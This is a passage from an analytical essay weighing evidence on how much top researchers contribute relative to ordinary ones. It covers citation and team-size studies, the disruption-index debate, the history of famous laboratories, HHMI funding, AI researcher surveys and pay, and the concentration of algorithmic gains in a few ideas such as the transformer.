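One citation is a low bar, so their result is weak evidence about exceptional physicists. Of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years, and Nintil notes that a department able to identify them in advance could avoid hiring them. If nobody can identify them in advance, hiring more ordinary-looking recruits is a way to find more exceptional ones.

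*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) is a large test of the Coles' main claim. It examined almost 870,000 papers published in 2003 and the earlier papers they cited. In all four broad fields, papers in the most-cited 1% drew more heavily on earlier top-1% papers than less successful papers did. The result was similar for references from 2002 alone, which were too new for authors to be citing them just because everyone else did. But the differences were much smaller in the physical sciences, which included computer science, than in the life and health sciences. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (Liu and Kunal, 2023), which covered over 30 million papers, also found a positive long-term link between a paper's citations and those of its references, although the short-term link was negative.

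Reference lists are an incomplete record of influence. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), MacRoberts and MacRoberts found that the bibliographies of a set of papers listed very little of what had influenced them. Nintil doubts that this is true of modern papers, and expects the missing credit to be even more concentrated among famous authors than the credit that citations record. Bornmann and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Even the best papers cite a fair amount of middling work, and nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. The citation studies are therefore evidence against the idea that all researchers contribute equally, but they can't show how many average researchers would equal one of the best.

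### Large teams and small teams

Ordinary researchers might match an exceptional one by dividing up knowledge that one person would struggle to master alone. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi documented a long rise in the size of research teams and found that teams' papers also receive more citations. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, report that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. These findings don't show that teamwork replaces talent, since leading scientists attract money and collaborators, and a large team may well consist of one exceptional person and several assistants.

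In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams more often opened new directions, drawing on older and less popular ideas, while large teams built on recent successes. They studied 44 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. Evans advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate projects. Under the search model, this is also the best approach when a few extreme successes matter most.

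Their measure, the disruption index, looks at what later papers cite:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means it has drawn attention to that work.

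The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later papers are to cite something on it, which raises B and R and pushes the disruption index, D, towards or below zero. Reference lists and teams have both grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 7.8 million articles and found that the effect of team size was no bigger than noise. With better controls, disruption rose with team size.

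Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the original finding, that disruption falls as team size grows, holds after controlling for reference length, citations and date. They attribute the opposite result to counting only five years of citations, because small teams' best work can take a decade or more to gain recognition.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle whether larger teams write less disruptive papers by running 320 versions of the statistical analysis on papers from 2000 to 2005. They kept the 60 versions they considered defensible, which compare papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, control for citation counts and allow at least ten years for citations. In 58 of the 60, larger teams were significantly less disruptive, but the effect was tiny.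 Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile of disruptiveness was much larger, at 30% of a standard deviation.

Huang and Xie reopened the dispute in October 2026. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo papers, the old disruption index rose with team size. They also introduced an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. On this index, average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones at least 94% of the time, while the old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time.

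The same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objected that the new index classes almost every important paper as disruptive. Most of a famous paper's references are obscure, and a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. The old index classes 107 Nobel-winning papers as developing earlier work, but the new one classes 106 of them as disruptive. One of those 106 is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium soon after another team had made one from rubidium.

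This is a good objection to the new index, but it doesn't explain why deleting references reversed the trend on the old one. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. Large teams could do that and also produce more disruptive work. The safest reading is that team size has a small effect on disruption and that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

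None of these studies accounts for the researcher time a large team uses. By Huang and Xie's figures, a paper by ten people is about a third more disruptive than a paper by one. If each of the ten could write a solo paper in the same time, they would produce far more disruptive work in total by working separately. The case for a large team therefore depends on projects that one person can't do alone.

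### When experiments are scarce

The exchange rates in the search model assume that ordinary researchers can make as many attempts as they like, but in AI most attempts need compute for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 experiments a year on a problem that needs an idea at 4 standard deviations. If the better researcher designs them all, the chance of at least one success is 74%. If ordinary researchers design them, it is 3%, however many researchers the laboratory employs, because hiring more people doesn't add compute. Ordinary researchers would need enough compute for about 43,000 experiments to match the better researcher's 74%.

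Extra people can still help by proposing more ideas than the laboratory can test, but only if they can judge which ones are promising. If ordinary researchers list several ideas and test the one that looks best, then with perfect judgment they need only four ideas for the tested one to be as good, on average, as the better researcher's. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the ideas, they need about 27. At a correlation of 0.25, they need more than 15,000. So when experiments are scarce, the number of people needed depends mostly on their research taste, and if their taste is poor enough, no realistic number is sufficient.

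Kremer's model leads to a similar conclusion. Skilled workers make fewer mistakes that waste expensive equipment, so firms profit from giving them more of it. If production takes ten tasks and capital has an exponent of 0.5, the same weight that Davidson and Houlden give to compute, a firm whose workers have a q of 0.99 uses about 2.3 times as much capital as one whose workers have a q of 0.95. Its output is also about 2.3 times as high, although its workers are only 4% more skilled.

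Cheaper experiments make the number of researchers matter more relative to their quality. A laboratory that tests ideas on very small models can try thousands of ordinary ones. But the ideas that succeed must still work at full scale, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in very small training runs were only a fraction of those in large ones.

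## Which research environments turned talent into breakthroughs?

The same researcher can do brilliant work in one laboratory and very little in another. Most accounts of why this happens look for what famous laboratories did differently. This method is seriously flawed because writers choose these laboratories for their success, and most of those laboratories hired exceptional people to begin with. Many forgotten laboratories may have had the same canteens, long corridors and relaxed managers. Comparing similar people with and without a practice gives much stronger evidence for it.

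### Five laboratories

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947. The Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge grew out of the small unit where Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs between 1943 and 1945. In AI, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. DeepSeek, a Chinese company started by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng in 2023, released models in 2024 and 2025 that rivaled leading American ones at a low reported cost.

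| Laboratory | Main source of money | Who chose the problems | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | AT&T's telephone business | Researchers, within fields useful to telephony | About 15,000 staff at its peak in the late 1960s, including 1,200 with PhDs |
| LMB | Medical Research Council | Leaders of small research groups | About 30 staff scientists when it opened in 1962 |
| Los Alamos | US Army | The directors, with one overriding goal | More than 2,000 staff by 1945 |
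| Google's transformer team | Google | The researchers themselves | Eight authors |
| DeepSeek | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Often the researchers, within the company's goal of better models | About 200 researchers |

These laboratories all had very good staff and funding that researchers didn't have to win project by project. They differ too much in size for size to explain their success.

### Exceptional people to begin with

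Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Labs and later became its president, "hired the best researchers he could find for the good of the system", according to the historian Jon Gertner, quoted in Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025). *Building for the future* (Pelham, 2013), written by the director of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes that lab's founding principle in nearly the same way, as hiring the brightest scientists possible and letting them decide what to do.

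The LMB is an example of how easily a laboratory can get credit for work done before it opened. When it opened in early 1962, Fred Sanger already had a Nobel Prize. By the end of the year Max Perutz, John Kendrew and Crick had them too, for work done in a university physics department. Perutz (1996), who founded the laboratory, recalls in *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology* looking for bench space in a butterfly museum and an abandoned cyclotron room. The famous canteen and the doors without locks came later, so they cannot explain the prizes of 1962. Their earlier unit already had steady money, freedom and an engineer, whose X-ray tube gave a beam ten times stronger than commercial ones. Perutz thought this equipment had made the first protein structures possible.

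Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig, who studied the LMB's archives and interviewed its scientists, credit its management for its breakthroughs. According to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), they point to small teams that share resources, reviews every five years that can end a project, and tenure without strict publication targets. But they studied only one laboratory, so they could not check whether less successful ones were managed the same way.

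Hiring alone could also explain some of the LMB's numbers. *The strategy behind one of the most successful labs in the world* (Department of Science Service, 2024) reports that 36% of the lab's output between 2015 and 2019 was in the most-cited 10% of the world's papers. With the variances that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists, a group would reach 36% if each member's Q, the model's measure of lasting ability, were about 2.8 times the median. Roughly one scientist in 80 has a Q that high, and an elite laboratory could plausibly hire only such people.

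### Money that lasts

Long-term funding has the strongest evidence of any practice in these laboratories. Perutz began X-ray work on hemoglobin in 1937, and the first rough structure of a protein, Kendrew's myoglobin, came 20 years later. The Rockefeller Foundation and then the Medical Research Council funded the work in between. *Inside the Nobel Prize factory* (Connor, 2002) reports that Sanger had many unproductive years between two prize-winning discoveries. When Pelham wrote, the council still provided more than 80% of the LMB's money, in five-year blocks, and the director could move it between groups as the science required.

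The best test of how funding terms affect research compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on ordinary grants. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, renews more than 80% of its investigators and gives two years of money to those it drops. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specific proposal and has a renewal rate that starts at about 30%. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences in their earlier records, it found that the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%.

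The investigators also published 35% more failures, meaning papers that received fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and his co-authors read this as a sign of greater risk-taking, and the investigators' papers also used more novel keywords. But the investigators wrote 39% more papers in total, so the share that failed hardly changed, while the share that reached the top 1% rose by about 41%. If all their work had simply improved, the share of failures should have fallen. The figures therefore suggest bolder work, though less strongly than the 35% increase alone seems to.

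Nintil doubts that the adjustment made the two groups comparable. The investigators had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointments and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers, so the unadjusted gap grew by only 16%. This figure understates the change because career totals include papers from before the appointment, but it is still far below 96%. HHMI's judges also interview finalists and learn things that publication records don't show. Nintil adds that the study overstates how much the funding terms differed, because fewer than 10% of standard NIH grants run for three years or less.

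An HHMI appointment brings prestige and money as well as time. HHMI status raised citations to investigators' existing papers by 12%. If the number of papers above a citation level falls with the square of that level, this increase would put about 25% more papers above any high citation threshold, even if the science is the same. Long-term funding probably helps, but its effect is likely well below 96%, and the evidence covers only scientists who were already outstanding.

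Nintil describes an argument for shorter commitments, a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which funders get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the weak ones early. This follows if the list of projects is fixed, but Nintil replies that scientists propose ambitious projects only if they expect enough time to finish them, so a funder known for stopping early would receive safer proposals. The LMB's five-year reviews are a compromise between stopping weak projects early and giving scientists time to finish ambitious ones.

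### Freedom to choose the problem

The transformer began as a researcher's own idea. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced it, credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with self-attention, which relates all the words to each other at once. Others joined from different teams. Steven Levy reported in *Wired* in 2024 that Noam Shazeer, who later proposed several of the design's main features, joined after overhearing a conversation in a corridor. The larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, so the group could try many variants without a large budget.

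Liang described something similar at DeepSeek in a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said researchers could use the computing cluster without asking for approval. One of the company's best-known methods, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, started as a young researcher's personal interest before the company formed a team to develop it. This is a founder's flattering description, and nobody has compared DeepSeek with a similar company that required approval.

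Even at the LMB, researchers' freedom had limits. Pelham recounts that when Greg Winter was up for tenure in the mid-1980s, Sanger suggested applying Winter's protein-engineering methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter then adapted mouse antibodies for use in people, which led to a new class of drugs and a Nobel Prize. The suggestion was valuable because Sanger had excellent research taste.

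Los Alamos shows that scientists can make breakthroughs without choosing their own goals. Its scientists had one goal and a deadline, but they could pursue different ways of reaching it. In 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer began working on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, although most of the laboratory favored a simpler gun design. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would detonate too early in a gun. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganized the laboratory around implosion that August, and the first test succeeded 11 months later. Keeping a small group on an unpopular approach saved the plutonium bomb. However, most of the physics was already known, so the case is better evidence about hard engineering than about finding new ideas.

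Heinze, von der Heyden and Pithan (2020), in *Institutional environments and breakthroughs in science*, tested a related claim on whole countries. Universities in Britain and the United States have considerable control over their appointments and research fields, while French and German ministries keep more of that control. Since the middle of the 20th century, Britain and the United States have had two to three times as many Nobel laureates per capita as France and Germany. But four countries are a very small sample, and they differ in much more than university autonomy. Germany lost two world wars and dismissed many of its best scientists, and many future laureates moved to the United States. If autonomy made each scientist more effective, laureates in Britain and the United States might also be expected to reach their prize-winning work faster, but they did not.

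The HHMI study doesn't settle the question either, because its investigators received freedom and long-term funding together. The evidence that good researchers should choose their own problems is therefore mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes come from very different places.

### Theorists next to builders

The Bell Labs group that invented the transistor included the theorist John Bardeen, the experimenter Walter Brattain, and specialists in chemistry and circuits. When an early design failed, Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were blocking the electric field, and Brattain tested the explanation with experiments. The LMB built mechanical and electronic workshops so that biologists could have new instruments made on site. US export rules restricted DeepSeek to chips that exchange data slowly. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units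 on each chip to manage communication and designed the model and the training code together.

Technical staff may also work better when they know what their work is for. In the lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975), Richard Feynman recalled that the Army had not told the young technicians who ran the calculating machines what their numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they worked at night and improved the procedure. Their output rose from three problems in nine months to nine problems in three months. Feynman adds that colored cards let the team run several problems at once, so better organization accounts for part of the gain.

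*Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) gives the most systematic evidence for the value of close contact between specialists. Hollingsworth and colleagues studied about 200 biomedical research organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They counted a discovery as major if it won or nearly won a leading prize. Before 1940, for example, ten Nobel nominations in any three years were enough. Only six organizations made many major discoveries, and the Rockefeller Institute in New York, now a university, made the most.

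The successful organizations brought together several fields, but not so many that people could not understand each other. Their scientists met constantly, at meals and in journal clubs, and their leaders could criticize people while supporting them. The study compared these organizations with respected ones that had rarely made major discoveries, including laboratories run by members of national academies. The comparison group more often had sharply separate departments, central control over budgets and research programs, or too many fields for their scientists to communicate. These problems were worse in very large organizations.

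The control group weakens the objection that success came only from hiring, because members of national academies are talented scientists. But the researchers knew which organizations had succeeded when they judged how well people communicated, and they relied partly on interviews. Scientists from a laboratory with several Nobel Prizes may remember its lunch conversations as more stimulating than they were. The comparison would be more convincing if the judges had not known the results.

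Rockefeller's early hiring also differed from Bell Labs'. Senior American professors would not risk moving to a new institute, so its director, Simon Flexner, recruited people from outside the established universities. Many were immigrants, and several were Jewish at a time of strong anti-Semitism. Part of the institute's success may have come from hiring talented people others had overlooked.

The evidence is weakest for small groups. Connor reports that LMB teams had three to five researchers, and that Pelham thought large groups tended to think along one line. But the large studies of team size find only small effects, and the direction of those effects is uncertain. Bell Labs and Los Alamos also did some of their best work in small groups, but thousands of laboratories that achieved nothing remarkable presumably used small groups too.

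### Why people left

Researchers who move can partly show whether a lab's success came from its environment or from the people it hired. Bardeen left Bell Labs in 1951, after his manager, William Shockley, had shut him and Brattain out of the most interesting transistor work. At the University of Illinois, he helped explain superconductivity and won a second Nobel Prize. Sanger won one prize for work in a university department and another for work at the LMB. Venki Ramakrishnan moved from the United States to the LMB because it offered the long-term support needed to find the structure of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. But Thomas Steitz and Ada Yonath, who shared the 2009 prize with him for this work, had studied the ribosome elsewhere. No single environment was essential, at least for scientists this good.

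Some researchers left because the mission changed. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and Oppenheimer and many senior scientists left once the war was over. At Google, all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left by 2023, most of them to start companies. One of them, Shazeer, left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had built with a colleague, though the company later brought him back.

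Economists have a theory that would explain why a large company might hold back such a product. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from its current product, and an inventor has an idea for a replacement that would earn $120 million a year but cost $30 million a year to provide. A startup could gain $90 million a year by using the idea. The established company would gain only $20 million in revenue, less than the cost, so it would rather not use it. But it would lose $100 million a year if the startup took its customers, so it can outbid the startup for the inventor and shelve the idea.

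Akcigit and Goldschlag's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* uses the job histories of about 760,000 American inventors, who produced 3.6 million patents granted between 2000 and 2016, to compare inventors hired by established firms with those hired by young ones. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* defines the established firms as those more than 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Inventors who joined them earned 12.6% more, but their innovative output fell by 6 to 11%. The share of inventors working for such firms was also growing.

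The theory predicts this, but other explanations remain. Inventors who expect to slow down may prefer a secure, well-paid job, and a large firm may keep more inventions secret or give inventors work that doesn't lead to patents. An average loss of 6 to 11% is also small compared with the differences between individual researchers. It could be larger for inventors whose ideas most threaten their employer's business, who probably matter most for breakthroughs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026) reports the related finding that older firms produce more but less impactful patents.

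Google fits the theory only partly. It published the transformer for anyone to use and soon used it in its own products, but it was slow to release a chatbot that could compete with its search engine. Worries about false or offensive answers would also explain the delay.

### Talent that never reaches research

All of these cases concern people who became researchers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) also covers people who did not, by following the careers of teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest measures ability before university and employers have had much influence. Each extra point, out of 42, is associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Half of Fields Medal winners since 1990 had been olympiad medalists.

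Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. At the rates above, these gaps are equivalent to scoring 16 to 19 points lower. The rich-country contestants therefore received about 2.3 times as many citations, a larger difference than the headline HHMI result. In American Economic Association data from the same study, contestants from high-income countries were generally more likely to earn a mathematics PhD at every score level.

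The missing mathematicians might have done equally valuable work in other fields. In a reply quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, Agarwal and Gaule said they found that contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a PhD in another subject, but not nearly enough to close the gap. They could not rule out valuable careers outside research. The comparison may even understate the loss, because a teenager with little coaching who matches the score of a well-coached rival is probably more talented.

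They estimate that bringing this lost talent fully into science could raise the world's production of knowledge by 10% or more. *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* cites a much larger estimate for the United States, that the country could have four times as much innovation if women, minorities and people from poor families became inventors at the same rate as men from rich families. That estimate assumes the additional inventors would be as productive as the existing ones. It also ignores competition for jobs, laboratories and funding, of the kind American mathematicians faced when Soviet émigrés arrived.

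A strong local employer can also keep talent in research. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's researchers were mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities and students finishing doctorates there. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers named on the company's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

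## How much more do the best AI researchers contribute?

AI companies rarely disclose which of their researchers did what, so the most direct estimates of how much these people differ come from asking them. For AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland questioned eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median answer was a factor of 6.25, compared with the factor of four that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed before seeing the answers.

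The respondents' median estimate for the part of the gap that comes from research taste was a factor of 3.25. If the parts multiply, writing the code and running the experiments account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The respondents apparently thought that top researchers stand out more for their judgment than for their engineering.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast, later surveyed 12 people about research taste. Its updated model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), sets the value of each experiment the top researcher selects at about 3.7 times the median researcher's. The top researcher here is at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best person in a company of 1,000. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, which gives a σ of about 0.42. A researcher at the 90th percentile then chooses experiments 1.7 times as valuable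 as the median researcher's, and one at the 99th percentile 2.7 times.

If taste is lognormal, each additional standard deviation should multiply it by the same factor. The 12 answers roughly fit this, because the factor per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as between the median and the best.

These gaps are much smaller than those in publication records. With the σ of about 1 that fits the journal data, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would have 22 times the median output. The gaps within AI companies are smaller partly because these companies hire selectively. AI 2027 guesses that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. The best person at such a company would then have about 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide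 median, but nobody has measured this.

### What eight or 12 answers can support

The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one changed answer can move it noticeably. If a typical answer were a factor of two above or below the median, sampling error alone would give a range of about 3.4 to 11, which includes the original guess of four.

The larger problem is that the respondents were friends of people forecasting very rapid AI progress and may share their outlook. More answers from the same circle would not fix this. The respondents also had to imagine a company that has never existed. Finally, colleagues judge who is best partly by past results, which include luck. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of those results, someone whose record is 6.25 times the median has, on average, 2.5 times the median skill. But colleagues see much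 more than a list of results, so their estimates should be discounted less than that.

Another survey that AI 2027 cites shows how much the wording can matter. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Asked directly how much faster AI would then progress, they gave an average of about five times. They also estimated the separate effects of better debugging, better priorities and so on, which multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer. Small surveys like these are reasonable evidence that insiders think the best researchers contribute several times as much as the median researcher, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of three from a factor of ten.

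Both surveys also leave out much of the influence that top researchers have on their colleagues. Suppose a company has 1,000 median researchers with equal compute and replaces one of them with someone whose experiments are 3.7 times as valuable. The total value of the company's experiments rises by 0.27%. If the new researcher also chooses the experiments for 49 colleagues, who run them as well as they ran their own, the total rises by 13.5%. A top researcher's contribution therefore depends heavily on how much of the company's work they direct.

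### What companies pay

Companies pay top researchers highly, and AI 2027 cites this as support for its ratios. The clearest case is Meta, which set out in 2025 to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted (Lutz, 2025). The investor Deedy Das said that Zuckerberg was offering at least $2 million a year, and more than $10 million to people at the big AI laboratories (Fortune, 2025).

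The largest reported offers went far beyond that. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of the University of Washington, agreed to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to New York Times figures cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and strong stock performance, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

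Some of these numbers are disputed. *Wired* reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, but Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports a similar exchange. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Stone replied that only a few leadership roles came with $100 million, as a total package rather than a signing bonus. Altman had a motive to exaggerate the offers, and Stone had a motive to play them down.

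Even the confirmed part of this market is hard to explain by skill alone. Top pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Deitke's reported deal averages $62.5 million a year, 125 times as much. The best researchers' advantage in skill can't have grown that much in eight years, but the budgets they influence have grown enormously. A researcher who chooses experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's adds the equivalent of $2.7 million of compute when directing $1 million of it a year, and $270 million when directing $100 million. At the larger budget, a salary of $62.5 million could be well worth paying.

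Deitke's reported pay exposes a problem with estimates that use wage-adjusted spending as the research input, because they would count him as 31 researchers earning $2 million each. The same method undercounts the best researchers in ordinary laboratories, where the best-paid people earn at most twice as much as their peers, but it could now overcount them in AI.

Pay can also exceed research value because a company is buying more than future research. A recruit from a rival knows which of the rival's experiments worked and which failed. That knowledge is very valuable to a company that is behind, but the field learns nothing new from the move. Hiring someone also takes that person away from a competitor, and a well-known name can attract other recruits. Bidding can also inflate pay, because if several companies estimate a person's value and the highest estimate wins, the winner has probably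 overestimated.

Other considerations suggest that pay understates the value of research. Employers normally pay researchers less than their research is worth, and other companies benefit for free from any method that becomes public. Researchers also accept less money for work or colleagues they prefer. Tulloch's refusal of a possible $1.5 billion doesn't show how good his research was, because as a founder he owned part of his startup and may have valued independence. The retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million that OpenAI offered in response to the recruiters mostly reflect how easily its staff could leave.

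### How the expensive hires turned out

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in July 2025 with a memo that named 11 key recruits. In April 2026 the team released Muse Spark, a model that reasons over images and text, and later released models that generate images and video. 凤凰网 describes Meta's recent models as competitive, so the company is again a serious competitor.

Several of the most prominent recruits have already left. Jiahui Yu, one of the original 11, and Ruoming Pang had both gone by August 2026, according to 智东西. Yu, who had helped lead the work on images and video, left after 14 months to found a company on a subject he considered vital and neglected. Tulloch had joined Meta on undisclosed terms a few months after refusing the first offer. He announced his departure in September 2026, having waited until the company launched its Muse models and assistant, according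 to Albergotti (2026), *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. His reason for leaving is unclear.

Other researchers moved in the opposite direction. Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI, and then to Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). With this much movement, learning a rival's secrets probably doesn't give a company a lasting advantage.

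Meta's recovery is weak evidence about the value of individual researchers. The company also spent heavily on compute, and catching up is easier than leading because other people have already shown what works. Recruits who knew their former employers' methods could have closed much of the gap without any new ideas. A fairer test would compare the people on Zuckerberg's list who accepted with those who declined, and follow what each group and its employers achieved, much as studies have compared scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. An outsider could hardly carry out this test because so much of the researchers' work is secret.

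### A few large ideas

If most progress came from a few ideas, the people who had them might matter far more than any survey suggests. The best breakdown of past gains is Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traces language models from the LSTM to the methods of 2023. They estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The percentages below are shares of the logarithm of that gain.

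| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |

Most of the smaller changes each improved efficiency by less than 1.5 times, and their gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues measured separate gains in very small models that would multiply to 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Adding up what many ordinary researchers achieved individually will therefore overstate what they achieved together.

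The degree of concentration is less certain than the table suggests. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the 2023 results are extrapolated far beyond that size. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. If the missing factor came entirely from small improvements, the transformer's share would fall to 59%.

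A change that barely affects efficiency can still matter for other reasons. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of these changes made training much more stable. They also note that their estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, reasoning models and most improvements in data.

Even if the gains are this concentrated, it doesn't follow that a few people were irreplaceable. The table ranks ideas by size, but a person's contribution also depends on how soon someone else would have had the idea. One way to score a contribution is to multiply the gain, in doublings, by the number of years until someone else would have found it. A 352-fold gain is about 8.5 doublings, so it scores 4.2 if a rival would have found it six months later. A 1.5-fold gain that nobody else would have found for ten years scores almost 6.

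*Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, cites two earlier translation networks that also aimed to avoid processing text one word at a time, one from DeepMind in 2016 and one from Facebook in May 2017. They show that several groups were working on the problem, but both used a different mechanism, convolution, so they don't show that any other group was about to invent the transformer.

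The rebalancing looks even easier to replace, because it corrected an earlier mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and little into more training text. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of their test models. In 2022, a DeepMind team repeated the measurements and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Any laboratory with enough compute to repeat the measurements carefully could probably have found the mistake. The 2022 paper has 22 authors and the transformer paper has eight, so a large gain from one idea doesn't have to be the work of one person.

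The value of finding an algorithm early also depends on compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and grew to 352-fold at 2023 levels, because companies were training much larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, someone who finds a method years before the compute exists speeds up nothing. Growth in compute can also make an idea easier to notice, since a method that looks unremarkable in a small test may clearly win in a large one. Several people would then tend to discover it at about the same time, all at companies with a lot of compute.

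Luck can also concentrate gains, so repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single large idea. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, was also lead author of a 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts networks, which run only part of a model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit that method with a roughly twofold gain. In 2020 he proposed a small change to the transformer's internal arithmetic, which Gundlach and colleagues include in their modern version of the transformer.

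Shazeer is a hand-picked example, and he worked at Google, which had more compute and more strong researchers than almost any other organization. A proper test would list who made each innovation, including the small ones, and check whether the same names recur more often than the number of ideas each person tried would predict. The number of failed ideas is the hardest part to find, because companies seldom publish failed experiments.

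## How do models of AI progress convert quality into quantity?

The median answer in the AI 2027 survey was that a company full of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one full of median researchers. Modelers can't put that answer directly into a growth model, because the model's research input, L, is a quantity. They have to decide how many ordinary researchers the difference is equivalent to, or change the formula to avoid this conversion.

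### Dividing research spending by a wage

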